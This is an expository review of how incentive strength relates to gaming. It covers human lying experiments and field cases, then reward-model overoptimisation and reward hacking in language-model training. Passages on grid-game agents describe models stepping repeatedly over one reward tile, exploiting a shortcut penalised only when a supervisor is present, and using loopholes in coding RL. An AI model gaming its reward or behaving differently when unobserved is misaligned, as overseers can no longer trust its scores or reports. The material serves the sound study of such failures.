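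### Ninety experiments and a flat line

The same paper is the largest collection of evidence on stakes in these games. It combines 90 studies with 44,390 participants in 47 countries. To compare coins, dice and coloured balls, Abeler and colleagues put all reports on one scale, where −1 is the report that pays least, 0 is what an honest group would earn on average and +1 is the report that pays most. The average was 0.234, so people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

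The most that a participant could gain ranged from a few cents to $50. An extra dollar changed the average report by −0.005 in comparisons between studies and by +0.003 in comparisons within studies. Over the whole range, straight lines with these slopes would fall by 0.25 or rise by 0.15, and neither change is trivial next to the average report of 0.234. The slopes look negligible partly because a dollar is a small unit on an axis that runs to 50. The data do rule out the possibility that people lie as much as they can once the stakes are high.

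There are other reasons not to read the flat line as proof that stakes never matter. A straight line fitted to a curve that rises and then falls can come out nearly flat. The collection also mixes die games with mind games, and stakes affected the two differently in San Diego. The $50 stakes come from Kajackaite and Gneezy, who point out that the conclusion about stakes depends largely on their own data, so the two papers do not independently confirm each other.

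Another meta-analysis, by Gerlach and colleagues (2019), covers 558 studies of dishonesty. It found that larger incentives increase lying in games where one player sends a message and a second player decides whether to believe it, but not in games where a person only reports to the experimenter.

*On the robustness of monetary stakes and lying* (2026) repeated the die-roll test with a broader online sample from the United Kingdom, because most earlier participants were students. It again found that lying did not change with the stake. *Incentives and lying in the cheating game* (2026), an experiment registered in April 2026, varies the incentive in an online die game and uses the share of reported 5s as its main outcome, as in San Diego.

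### A steep rise for about a dollar

*Preferences for Truthfulness* (Gibson, Tanner and Wagner, 2013) reports the clearest increase in gaming with the size of the incentive. In the experiment, 261 students at the University of Zurich played a chief executive whose company had earned 31 cents per share when the market expected 35. Each student chose between announcing 35 cents, which always paid 1.50 Swiss francs, and announcing the true figure, and made this choice at five levels of payment for the truth, from 0.30 to 1.50 francs.

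| Extra pay for the false figure, in francs | Announced the false figure |
|---|---|
| 0 | 18.0% |
| 0.30 | 47.9% |
| 0.60 | 68.6% |
| 0.90 | 77.0% |
| 1.20 | 78.9% |

The rate of lying rises at every step. The largest gain from lying was 1.20 francs, a little over a dollar at the time. About one dollar raised the rate by 61 points in Zurich, while increasing the stake from $1 to $50 had no noticeable effect in the San Diego die game. The same sum of money need not create the same pressure in two experiments, even when both are on students.

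Differences between the set-ups could explain this. Gibson and colleagues told the students that announcing 35 cents was legal, which removed much of the reason to fear exposure. The students also saw the five payments one after another, so they could easily notice the change, whereas each participant in San Diego saw only one stake. And 18 per cent of the students chose the false figure even when it paid nothing extra, although the students as a group rated it as dishonest. Some of them may have seen it as part of a chief executive's job.

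Gibson and colleagues also asked how strongly each student believed that truthfulness should not be traded for money. Students with high scores reacted less to the payments, but even at the highest possible score, the estimated effect of more money was to increase lying. How much less they reacted depends on the statistical scale, for the reasons Loftus gave about interactions, but the direction of the money's effect does not.

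### Experiments in which larger sums reduce cheating

In 2008 Mazar, Amir and Ariely published experiments in which participants worked on 20 number puzzles in private and reported how many they had solved. According to Kajackaite and Gneezy's summary, raising the pay from $0.50 to $2 per puzzle made no difference to cheating. In a further experiment with rates of $0.10, $0.50, $2.50 and $5, people cheated a little at the two lower rates and not at all at the two higher ones. Mazar and colleagues argued that people cheat only as far as they can still think of themselves as honest, and that this becomes harder when more money is involved.

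Replication has weakened Mazar and colleagues' explanation for the drop in cheating at higher pay, but has not tested whether the drop is real. In another of the 2008 experiments, participants who had first tried to recall the Ten Commandments claimed to have solved 1.45 fewer puzzles than participants who had recalled books, according to the *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*. That project repeated the experiment in many laboratories, and across 19 replications with 4,674 people, the Ten Commandments group claimed 0.11 more puzzles (95 per cent confidence interval −0.09 to 0.31). FORRT, an open-science group that keeps an atlas of replications, lists only this project in its entry on *The Dishonesty of Honest People*.

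Other experiments have also found that dishonesty falls at high stakes. Balasubramanian, Bennett and Pierce (2017), in *The wages of dishonesty*, paid online workers in India for each head they reported in six coin flips, and the highest rewards exceeded the workers' average daily wage. Dishonesty rose to a maximum as the reward increased from $0.50 to $3 per head, and fell at higher rewards. This is an interior peak in gaming, at least on the dollar axis. Balasubramanian and colleagues also count the rise as a new finding, because it appeared at incentives larger than those in most earlier research.

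Le Maux, Masclet and Necker (2021), in *Monetary Incentives and the Contagion of Unethical Behavior*, found a fall in lying with a different method. Their 560 students in Rennes opened numbered boxes on a screen and reported the first number they saw, over 20 rounds. The computer recorded the number in each box, so the researchers could identify every lie. A reported 6 paid €0.60, €6 or €24, and lower numbers paid proportionally less. Among students who heard nothing about how others behaved, the average rates of lying at these three stakes were 32.5, 31.6 and 20.0 per cent. Among students who learned after each round how many others in their group had been honest, they were 33.6, 35.1 and 22.9 per cent. The second group's rate peaked at the middle stake, but its rise from the lowest stake was not significant, and the only clear change in either group is the drop at the highest stake.

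Fear of punishment doesn't seem to explain that drop. The instructions made clear that nobody would punish a wrong report, and participants said in a questionnaire afterwards that they had not worried about penalties. They may still have felt worse about lying for €24 than for €6.

### The stake is not a single number

Le Maux and colleagues noticed that raising the stakes in their game also made honesty more profitable. Suppose a student sees a number worth m and reports one worth n, and the researchers multiply all payments by x. The gain from lying is x(n − m), while the cost of lying, V(xn), depends on everything the liar receives. If people value each euro equally, a larger x makes lying more attractive only when

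V′ < (n − m)/n,

where V′ is the extra cost of lying per extra euro received. For a student who sees a 3 and reports a 6, the right-hand side is one half, so lying becomes more attractive with the stakes if each extra euro adds less than 50 cents of lying cost. For a student who sees a 5 and reports a 6, the limit is about 17 cents. If the true cost is 30 cents, higher stakes push the first student towards lying and the second towards honesty. If V′ itself grows with the amount, lying first rises and then falls.

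In *The relative and absolute gain of dishonesty*, the registration of an online experiment with a wheel of fortune, Le Maux and Necker (2021) suggested that most studies might find no effect of stakes because they multiply the payments for both success and failure. Necker and Le Maux (2026) report in *How Absolute and Relative Payoffs Shape Dishonesty* that raising the level of pay reduced dishonesty, while widening the difference between the two payments increased it.

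One scheme might pay €1 for failure and €2 for success, a second €10 and €11, and a third €10 and €20. Moving from the first to the second raises only the level of pay, so on these results cheating should fall. Moving from the second to the third mainly raises the difference, so cheating should rise. Moving from the first to the third raises both, so cheating could go either way. No single ordering from "low stakes" to "high stakes" captures all three. A researcher who wants an ordered axis has to hold one of the sums fixed, as Gibson and colleagues did with the pay for lying.

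This can't be the reason for the flat die-game results in San Diego, because honest losers there received nothing, whatever the stake. But the 2026 experiment was a mind game, in which nobody could prove a lie, and a higher level of pay still reduced dishonesty, so something besides fear of exposure can offset temptation.

### Flat averages and the people behind them

Even on a well-ordered axis, average cheating can stay flat while individuals respond to the stakes. In 2017 Hilbig and Thielmann tested the same people repeatedly at different stakes, including some above €100. "Corruptible individuals" cheated more as the sums grew, while "small sinners" tended to cheat less. "Brazen liars" cheated for almost any amount, and honest people didn't cheat even for large ones.

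Suppose each of the first two groups makes up a fifth of a population. As the stake rises from €1 to €100, the corruptible go from never lying to always lying, and the small sinners do the reverse. The average rate of lying stays the same, although two fifths of the people have changed their behaviour. If there were twice as many corruptible people, the average would rise. So the average curve can slope in different directions in different experiments because the mix of participants differs, even if each type responds to money in the same way everywhere.

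Experiments that test each person at one stake, as in San Diego, can't separate these types. They estimate the average curve, which is the right one for an organisation that pays everyone the same bonus but a poor guide to how any one employee responds.

### Hospitals, executives and schools

Outside the laboratory, incentives often vary in strength because prices or contracts differ. Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, pays hospitals by diagnosis, and many diagnoses have a higher-paying code for patients with complications. A 1988 rule change widened the payment gap between the two codes more for some diagnoses than for others. Leemore Dafny reported in 2005 that hospitals shifted patients into the higher-paying codes most where the payment had risen most, and that the shift was especially strong at for-profit hospitals. Dafny found little sign that these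 patients received more or better care.

Unlike the die games, the hospital evidence comes from a real organisation whose staff choose codes as part of their work. It supports the claim that use of a code rises with the money paid for it. This is an average tendency, so use could still fall at the largest price gaps, where an auditor might be most likely to look.

Gibson and colleagues cite Bergstresser and Philippon (2006), who similarly found more manipulation of reported earnings at firms where the chief executive's pay depended more on the share price. These firms manipulated earnings through accounting entries that leave room for judgement. Firms choose their own pay schemes, so those that tie pay closely to the share price may differ in other ways that also affect their accounts. There is also no separate record of what the earnings really were, so the study provides a curve for gaming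 but not for the true outcome.

In schools, by contrast, researchers can give pupils a second test. In the 1990s, Kentucky rewarded and sanctioned schools according to their results on a state test, while samples of pupils also took a national test that carried no rewards. Koretz and Barron (1998) found far larger gains on the state test than on the national one. The two tests give two points on an outcome trace, with starting and ending values for both the proxy and a stand-in for the true outcome. But the whole state had the same programme, so there was no range of incentives over which to draw a curve.

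Part of the gain on a rewarded test can be real improvement. The American Economic Association's *Learning to cheat* (2018) describes an experiment in Mexican high schools that paid students for good exam results. Scores rose partly because of more learning and partly because of more cheating, which the scores alone would not have shown.

*Are You Paying Your Employees to Cheat* compared actual and claimed output in a paid laboratory task. Participants made words from jumbled letters over seven rounds and reported their own totals, while the researchers counted the correct words. Some participants earned a fixed rate per word, some competed for a bonus, and some earned a bonus for reaching a target. They produced about the same number of correct words under all three schemes, but those with a target over-claimed significantly more. The schemes are different kinds of incentive, and there is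 no basis for placing a competition above or below a target on a pressure axis. The study therefore compares conditions and would not trace a curve even if it included more schemes.

None of these field studies has both a graded incentive with at least three levels and an independent measure of what the proxy stands for. Dafny's study comes closest, because its price gaps varied and it included some measures of care. But a diagnosis code stands for how ill the patient was, not how good the care was, and measuring illness independently would require someone to re-examine the patients or their records.

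### Why two levels are not enough

Most evaluations of incentives compare results before and after the incentive is introduced, or compare a group that has the incentive with one that doesn't. Such studies, like the Kenyan prize trial, have only two levels of pressure, so they cannot show a peak between them.

The die game in San Diego shows how much can depend on the choice of levels. Suppose that Kajackaite and Gneezy had tested only two stakes:

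| Stakes tested | Reported wins | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|
| $1 and $20 | 25% and 33% | cheating rises |
| $20 and $50 | 33% and 23% | cheating falls |
| $1 and $50 | 25% and 23% | almost no change |

None of the differences between these groups is significant, so chance could account for all three results. If the rates were exact, each study's result would hold for the two stakes it compared but not for the whole curve.

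*Externalities, stakes, and lying* (Gneezy and Kajackaite, 2020) tested two incentive levels. Participants in Berlin saw a number from 1 to 10 on a computer, which recorded it, and earned either €1 or €5 per point reported. At the low stakes 41 per cent inflated their number, and at the high stakes 40 per cent did. The top payment rose from €10 to €50, a wide range, but lying could have peaked at a top payment of €25 and then fallen. The nearly equal rates at the two ends don't make a peak between them more or less likely.

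In the same study, the effect of harming another person also depended on the stakes. In a second version, every euro that the sender gained by lying came out of another participant's pay. This reduced the average report from 7.78 to 7.05 at the low stakes of €10, but at the high stakes of €50 senders lied about as much in both versions, with averages of 7.50 and 7.34. A test at €50 alone would therefore have given little sign that people lie less when lying harms someone else.

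The smallest school experiment that could show an interior peak would randomly assign schools to no bonus, a moderate bonus or a large one, and give every pupil an unrewarded exam as well as the rewarded one. The peak would appear only if the moderate bonus were close enough to it. If learning scores were 50 with no bonus, 70 at $20 and 40 at $100, and changed linearly between those points, a moderate bonus of $20 would reveal the peak. A moderate bonus of $80 would instead give scores of 50, 47.5 and 40, and learning would seem to fall from the start.

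## Does the true outcome peak and fall when models are optimised harder?

In several experiments on models, the true outcome peaks and then falls. In others it only levels off, and in most of the small simulated environments tried so far it never falls. No monotone rescaling of pressure can turn one of these shapes into another, so researchers can use them to test theories of gaming without a unit of pressure. A theory might predict that the true outcome rises steadily, levels off, peaks and falls, or ends below where it started.

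### Normal errors cannot produce a peak

Let G be the true value of an answer and let its proxy score be M = G + ξ, where ξ is the proxy's error. In the simplest model, G and ξ are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. Write

b = Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ)).

The covariance of G with M is Var(G), so the covariance of G − bM with M is Var(G) − b(Var(G) + Var(ξ)), which is zero. For jointly normal variables, zero covariance means independence. The remainder G − bM therefore averages zero at every proxy score, so answers with proxy score m have an average true value of bm.

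Any method that chooses answers by proxy score alone therefore gets an average true value of b times the average proxy score, so more pressure raises the true outcome whenever it raises the proxy score.

Making the error depend on the goal doesn't add a peak as long as the two remain jointly normal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out the case where G and ξ have covariance c. The slope then becomes

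(Var(G) + c) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ) + 2c).

If the variances of G and ξ are 1 and 4 and c is −1.5, the slope is −0.25 and the true outcome falls from the start. Majka and El-Mhamdi exclude this case by assuming that the goal varies more than the error. But the relationship is still a straight line, so the true outcome rises, stays flat or falls throughout.

In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. No jointly normal model can fully explain this, although normal noise may still account for part of the gap between the two scores. Real scores are also not quite normal. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* plots 8,192 gold scores for each of four prompts, and all four distributions have a longer tail of bad answers than a normal distribution.

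### How the tail of the error changes the curve

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) mostly keep the goal and the error independent but try other distributions. They model pressure as selection, keeping only the answers whose proxy score is at least m and then raising m. The result depends on how much more likely good answers are than bad ones to pass the threshold.

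Suppose true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an answer worth g passes a threshold m if its error is at least m − g. If errors are normal, the ratio of the pass rate for answers worth 1 to the pass rate for answers worth 0 grows without limit as m rises, so the average true value of the answers that pass keeps rising.

With exponential errors, the chance that the error exceeds x is e^(−λx). An answer worth 1 is then e^λ times as likely to pass as an answer worth 0, for any threshold m of at least 1. Raising the threshold further therefore discards the same proportion of good and bad answers.

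Very large errors are much more common when errors follow a power law. If the chance of an error above x falls as 1/x³, an answer worth 1 is (m/(m − 1))³ times as likely to pass a threshold of m as an answer worth 0. That is 8 times at m = 2 but only 1.33 times at m = 11, so a high threshold hardly distinguishes good answers from bad ones.

The table gives the average true value of the answers that pass, for exponential errors with a mean of 0.1 and for power-law errors of at least 0.1.

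| Threshold on the proxy score | Exponential errors | Power-law errors |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.07 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 11 | 0.90 | 0.52 |

The exponential curve is exactly flat from m = 1 onwards, so its plateau survives every rescaling. The power-law curve peaks at about 0.92 and then returns towards 0.50, the level expected from choosing at random, because the highest proxy scores come almost entirely from large errors.

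If both the goal and the error follow power laws, the result of selection tends to depend on which has the heavier tail. When the goal's tail is heavier, high proxy scores mostly reflect high true values, so selection works well. When the error's tail is much heavier, the true outcome eventually falls, but this can happen very late. In one numerical example, El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that the fall began only when selection kept about one answer in four million (2²²). A best-of-n experiment with a few thousand samples would show only the rise.

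That example also shows that a stopping rule can end selection too early. Based on other cases, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest keeping at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the answers, where ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal before selection. With a correlation of 0.99, that would mean keeping at least the top 14 per cent. In the late-peaking example, following the rule would mean stopping at one answer in 256, long before the true outcome started to fall.

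For log-normal errors, their numerical calculations showed the true outcome rising, falling and then rising again to above its first peak. They haven't proved this and caution that it may not hold for other error sizes.

In a model with independent errors, the average true outcome cannot end below where it started. An answer worth g passes if its error is at least m − g, and the probability of this never decreases as g rises. A better answer is therefore at least as likely to pass as a worse one, so selection cannot lower the average.

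To end below the start, the error has to depend on the true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which worse answers have heavier-tailed errors, and the average true value falls without limit as the threshold rises. Majka and El-Mhamdi give another, in which true values cannot be negative and large errors occur mostly when the true value is small. For large m, the average true value is about

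(η/m)^(b − 1),

where η is the smallest possible error and b is now a number that is larger when the error's tail is lighter. Raising m tenfold divides the average by 100 if b is 3 and by 1,000 if b is 4. The lighter tail does more damage here, which is the reverse of what happens with independent errors.

Errors that depend on the true value can also cause a fall without heavy tails. Suppose the true value has a standard normal distribution. The proxy is exact for answers worth less than −1 or more than 1, but has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2 for the ordinary answers in between. As the threshold on the proxy rises, the average true value of the selected answers climbs from 0 to about 0.74, drops to about 0.31 and then climbs towards 1. The drop occurs because a moderate threshold favours answers that really are good, while a higher one selects mostly ordinary answers with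 large errors, which are more common than answers that are truly that good.

### Two meanings of "weak" and "strong"

The split between weak and strong Goodhart by near-zero or negative correlation comes from El-Mhamdi and Hoang, who measure the correlation among the answers that pass. Majka and El-Mhamdi use four categories. All four depend on where the average true value ends up, and two also use the correlation:

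| Category | Average true value under ever stronger selection | Correlation among selected answers |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | approaches its maximum | stays positive |
| Benign | approaches its maximum | approaches zero |
| Weak | stays below some level short of its maximum | not part of the definition |
| Strong | approaches its minimum | not part of the definition |

The limits stay the same under any monotone rescaling of the proxy. A rescaling φ turns the condition M > m into φ(M) > φ(m), which selects the same answers and therefore gives the same average true value.

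Rescaling the proxy can change the correlation, including its sign. Suppose three equally likely answers pass, with proxy scores of 1, 2 and 3 and true values of 2, 0 and 3. The correlation is about 0.33. Rescaling the proxy scores to 0, 9 and 10 preserves their order but changes the correlation to about −0.10. Whether a given degree of selection counts as "strong" by the 2024 definition may therefore depend on the proxy's scale.

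The power-law curve that peaks at 0.92 and returns to 0.50 is strong under the 2024 definition, because the correlation turns negative. It is weak under the formal 2025 definition, because the average stays below 1 and doesn't approach 0. The exponential plateau at 0.90 is also weak under the 2025 definition. So the newer versions of weak and strong are safe to use across different proxies, but they don't show whether a curve has a peak.

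*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that the strong regime is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI, because real errors are unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for milder outcomes. It also argues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, which fits the late-peaking example well. The first claim depends on how often each kind of error occurs in practice, but the theorems show only that each shape is possible.

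### A peak without random error

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the peak to limits on what a model can do. For example, suppose a tutor has one hour to divide between explaining a subject and drilling for the exam. If the tutor spends x hours explaining and y hours drilling, the pupil's learning is 2x + y and the exam gain is x + 2y. The tutor starts at x = y = 0 and always makes the change that raises the exam gain fastest.

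At first the tutor spends more time on both activities, with twice as much drilling as explaining. The hour is full at 20 minutes of explaining and 40 of drilling, when learning is 1.33 and the exam gain is 1.67. After that, the tutor can raise the exam gain only by replacing explaining with drilling. If the whole hour goes to drilling, the exam gain reaches 2 but learning falls to 1. Learning therefore peaks when the tutor runs out of time, even though neither formula contains noise.

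Karwowski and colleagues apply the same geometry to *Markov decision processes*, simulated worlds in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions. They describe each way of behaving by how often the agent takes each action in each state, giving later steps less weight. Total reward is a linear function of these frequencies, and the possible frequencies form a solid with flat faces. If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90 degrees apart, following the proxy through the interior raises both. At a face the path has to turn, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

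The true outcome is less likely to peak and fall when the proxy points in a direction closer to the true reward. In the tutor example, the two formulas are 37 degrees apart. If the exam gain were 2x + 1.5y, they would be 10 degrees apart. Once the hour was full, the tutor would then replace drilling with explaining, and learning would rise to 2 without falling.

Karwowski and colleagues generated grid worlds, random worlds and branching trees of many sizes to see how common the fall is. In each run they made ten proxies by mixing a true reward with an unrelated one in different proportions, then trained on each proxy at 27 levels of pressure. They measured the *normalised drop height*, which is the highest true reward at any level minus the true reward at full pressure. Rewards are scaled so that the worst possible behaviour scores 0 and the best scores 1. In the tutor example the drop height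 would be about 0.17. Rescaling the pressure axis doesn't change the drop height, because it compares a peak value with an end value.

The true reward dropped in 19.3 per cent of the experiments, which produced 30,400 data points. In the rest, it was highest at full pressure. A drop was therefore common in these worlds but not the usual result. The percentage counts any drop, however small, and depends on how many of the proxies were close to the true reward, so it doesn't estimate how often commercial models are trained past a peak.

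Karwowski and colleagues also derive a rule for stopping training before the true reward falls. The rule needs an upper limit θ on the angle between proxy and true reward. Training stops when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its steepest possible gain. For the tutor, the gain is 2.24 per unit until the hour is full and 0.71 afterwards. With θ at 37 degrees the cut-off is 1.34, so the rule stops the tutor exactly at the peak. In the experiments the rule prevented every fall, but on average it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the environment, because it stops early enough to prevent a fall in any true reward within the angle.

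### A ceiling is not a plateau

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* asks how much true reward a given amount of preference data can support. If a proxy has learned from M comparisons and the model may move K nats from its starting point, the paper shows that the average gain in true reward is at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Without the constants, the law is √min(log M, K).

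The limit that depends on K holds for any selection from normally distributed rewards. The limit that depends on M comes from the number of relevant answers in the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, about 2pM of them relevant to the prompt, and the data contain no information about the rest. Even someone who knew the true reward of every relevant answer in the data could only pick the best of them, and the best of 2pM draws from a normal distribution is on average at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) above the mean. With 1,000 relevant answers, the ceiling stops rising at about 6.9 nats, at a gain of 3.7 standard deviations.

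Depending on the proxy, the true outcome can still fall while the ceiling stays flat. In the paper's construction, an answer's proxy score is its expected true reward given the comparisons. The average proxy score therefore equals the average true reward, so more optimisation cannot lower the true reward. The true reward can fall only if the proxy overrates some answers, as a trained reward model may do with answers unlike its training data.

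A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the gold scores, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The researchers applied best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples, or about 8 nats, to 128 prompts that the proxies had not seen in training. They fitted their law to the highest gold score that each proxy reached. That score is the same whether the curve falls afterwards, levels off or is still rising at 8,192 samples, so even a perfect fit would not favour a plateau over a fall. The fits do support the claim that proxies trained on more comparisons reach higher peaks. This trend persisted when the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the preference labels.

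Rescaling the pressure axis can reconcile the two formulas of Gao and colleagues, but not the fall in their gold scores with the plateau that Wang and colleagues found. The two set-ups may behave differently, or the models that plateaued may not have moved far enough from their starting point to reach a fall.

### Peaks without a separate reward model

Rafailov and colleagues found that the true outcome peaks in methods with no separate reward model to exploit. These methods train a language model to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. They tested three such methods (DPO, IPO and SLiC) on models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using seven settings for how far each model could move from its starting point.

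With all three methods, the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to a reference rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Runs with loose limits often did best after only a quarter of the training data, then got worse while their KL divergence kept rising. The checkpoints of such a run are in the same order whether sorted by training time or by KL divergence, so the fall appears on both axes.

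The height of the peak and the size of the fall depended on the model and the training method. The smallest model did worst, moved furthest in KL under the same settings and started to decline almost at once. The largest model declined less, and with IPO it showed little or no decline. Rafailov and colleagues also corrected for length, since models trained this way tend to write longer and longer answers. The correction didn't remove the fall and may have made it worse, so the models exploited more than length.

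### Penalising unusual answers

If peaks come from reward models overrating unfamiliar answers, penalising unfamiliarity should reduce the fall. Yu, Wu and Block tested this with best-of-n in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026). They trained a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on the language model's ordinary answers. The network's errors are larger on unfamiliar answers, so they can serve as a measure of unfamiliarity. They then chose answers by reward score alone, by lowest error alone, or by reward score minus a multiple of the error.

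The language model answered questions from three benchmarks, with up to 512 samples per question. The table gives the highest accuracy across all sample counts, followed by the accuracy at 512 samples.

| Selection method | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward score only | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
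| Familiarity only | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

All three methods share the number of samples as an axis, and they return the same answer when there is only one sample. Selection by reward score has the lowest peak and the largest fall on every benchmark. Combining the scores works best on GSM8K, which supplied the training questions for the small network. Familiarity alone works best on the harder benchmarks, where the reward model was so unreliable that ignoring it gave better results. The peaks are in accuracy, so they would also survive a change of outcome scale.

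Under the combined method, accuracy on GSM8K falls 1.5 points from its peak in Yu and colleagues' figures, although they describe it as rising steadily. Some of that fall may be chance, because the highest of several noisy measurements tends to be too high. The penalty clearly shrinks the fall, but these figures don't show that it makes accuracy rise steadily.

When Yu and colleagues trained the network to reproduce a random network's features instead of the reward model's, accuracy on GSM8K at 512 samples never exceeded 74.9 per cent. Measuring unfamiliarity seems to help only when the measure uses features relevant to the task.

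### A proxy that rises while the true outcome stays low

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on text versions of simple grid games. Each game has an observed reward, used for training, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designers wanted. In a boat race, for example, the observed reward is given for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, while the hidden reward measures progress around the track.

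Every model learned to step back and forth over one arrow. For the two larger models, the observed reward rose to about 22 and the hidden reward ended near zero, against a maximum of about 50. In another game, a shortcut carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present. There the hidden reward stayed near zero for the smallest models. It reached about 10 in the better runs of the 7-billion-parameter model and about 25 for the 14-billion-parameter one, while the observed rewards reached about 25 and 40. Larger models therefore did better on the hidden reward, but a gap of roughly 15 points remained. (The training of the largest model stopped before its scores had settled.)

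Çağatan and Zhao don't report a clear peak in the hidden reward. They attribute the gap to poor exploration, because the models find a trick that scores well almost immediately and never try the intended route. In the tutor example, by contrast, the proxy and the true outcome improve together until the hour is full. If a model finds the trick first, there may be no early period of real improvement, and stopping sooner would not help.

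*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) also shows that a reward model's accuracy on fixed answers is a poor guide to how it performs under optimisation pressure. *Generative* reward models are language models that write out their judgements. Those that reasoned before judging did better on fixed test answers than those that gave only a verdict, but the ranking usually reversed when the researchers trained language models against them. Larger reward models led to better gold scores, even when they were larger than the model being trained. Gao and colleagues found the same ranking by size.

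### Gaming at every step of training

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) measured gaming directly throughout 325 reinforcement-learning runs on programming problems. The training environments contained loopholes that let a model collect the reward without solving the problem, and a detector counted the answers that used them. The paper defines the *onset* of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers use a loophole.

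Some models that exploited loopholes more often before training took much longer to reach this point than models with lower initial rates. The order of the problems, the number of answers sampled per problem and the learning rate all changed the onset, even for the same starting model. The onset came earlier with more answers per problem, and also when training moved from easy problems to hard ones. It also varied between runs with identical settings, so each set of conditions has a range of onsets.

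Deng and colleagues then built a simulator that tracks the probabilities of correct, hacking and other answers for each problem. They fitted it to 10 runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict the onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight new sets of conditions. The median predicted onset was off by 11.3 per cent on average, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85. Estimates from five real runs under each set of conditions were less accurate, with an error of 23.5 per cent and a rank correlation of 0.67.

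The 11.3 per cent is measured in training steps and would change on another axis. The rank correlation depends only on the order in which conditions reach the onset, so it survives any rescaling of steps that is the same for all conditions. But converting steps into KL divergence might rescale the conditions differently, because a step with a high learning rate can move a model further than a step with a low one. Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to choose a better order for the same problems, which delayed the onset by 96.6 per cent in real training runs.

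## How can a peak or a steady rise be established from a few noisy levels?

If pressure has no effect, the highest outcome in a study of four levels still has a 50% chance of falling at one of the two middle levels. Noise produces apparent peaks much more often than steady rises, so the two patterns need different amounts of evidence.

### What chance alone produces

Suppose the true curve is flat and a study measures it at k levels, with independent, identically distributed errors that never tie. Then all k! orders of the outcomes are equally likely.

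Each of the k levels is equally likely to produce the highest outcome, and k − 2 of them are interior, so the highest outcome is interior with probability (k − 2)/k.

A full single peak is a stricter pattern, in which the outcomes rise at every step up to one interior level and fall at every step after it. Each of the other k − 1 outcomes can go to the left or right of the highest one, and these choices fix the whole order because outcomes on the left must rise and those on the right must fall. Two of the 2^(k−1) possible arrangements put all the other outcomes on one side, which gives a steady rise or a steady fall. So of the k! possible orders, 2^(k−1) − 2 have an interior peak and only one is a steady rise.

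| Levels | Highest outcome is interior | Full single peak | Steady rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 2 of 6 (33%) | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| 4 | 50% | 6 of 24 (25%) | 1 of 24 (4.2%) |
| 6 | 67% | 30 of 720 (4.2%) | 1 of 720 (0.14%) |
| 10 | 80% | 510 of 3,628,800 (0.014%) | 1 of 3,628,800 |

A rise and fall over four levels, like that in the San Diego die game, is therefore weak evidence of a peak. If a researcher tests four separate games with four levels each and every true curve is flat, the chance of at least one full single peak is 68 per cent. With ten levels, a full single peak would be strong evidence against a flat curve. But noise usually breaks up the pattern even when the true curve has a peak, so a ragged sequence is not evidence against a peak.

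False peaks are even more common when the true curve rises and then levels off. Suppose the true outcomes at four levels are 50, 70, 70 and 70, and the errors are only a point or two. The highest measurement is equally likely to come from any of the last three levels, so it is interior two times in three. Half the time, the measurements form a full single peak, rising to an interior level and falling after it. A plateau is often the main alternative to a peak, so ruling out a flat curve is not enough to establish one.

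The table also assumes that the errors are independent and have the same distribution. If one of the two middle levels has far noisier data than the other three, the highest outcome is at a middle level about two times in three. Checkpoints from a single training run are not independent, because each one starts from the parameters of the one before. If each score equals the previous score plus a random change equally likely to be up or down, the scores of four checkpoints rise steadily one time in eight, rather than one time in 24. Using a separate run for each level would avoid this problem.

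### Why a significant quadratic term does not show a peak

Researchers usually look for a peak by fitting y = a + bx + cx² and testing whether c is negative. Simonsohn (2018), in *Two Lines*, showed that this method can find an inverted U in y = log x, which always rises.

To see how, suppose a gold score rises by exactly one point with every doubling of n in best-of-n sampling, from 0 at n = 1 to 6 at n = 64. The least-squares quadratic through these seven points is approximately

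0.67 + 0.225n − 0.00224n².

The fitted quadratic peaks at about n = 50 and falls by 0.4 points by n = 64, although the score rose at every step. More data would only make the quadratic coefficient c more significant. The same scores form a straight line when plotted against log n, and c is then zero, as expected, since rescaling changes curvature.

Some researchers use a stricter version that also requires the fitted curve to slope up at the lowest level and down at the highest. In this example the fitted slopes at those levels are +0.22 and −0.06, so with enough data the stricter version fails too. In the blog post *Two-lines* (2017), Simonsohn explains that the stricter version works only if the true relationship is quadratic. Under some realistic conditions quadratic tests can produce false positives 100 per cent of the time, and under others they never detect a real U-shape.

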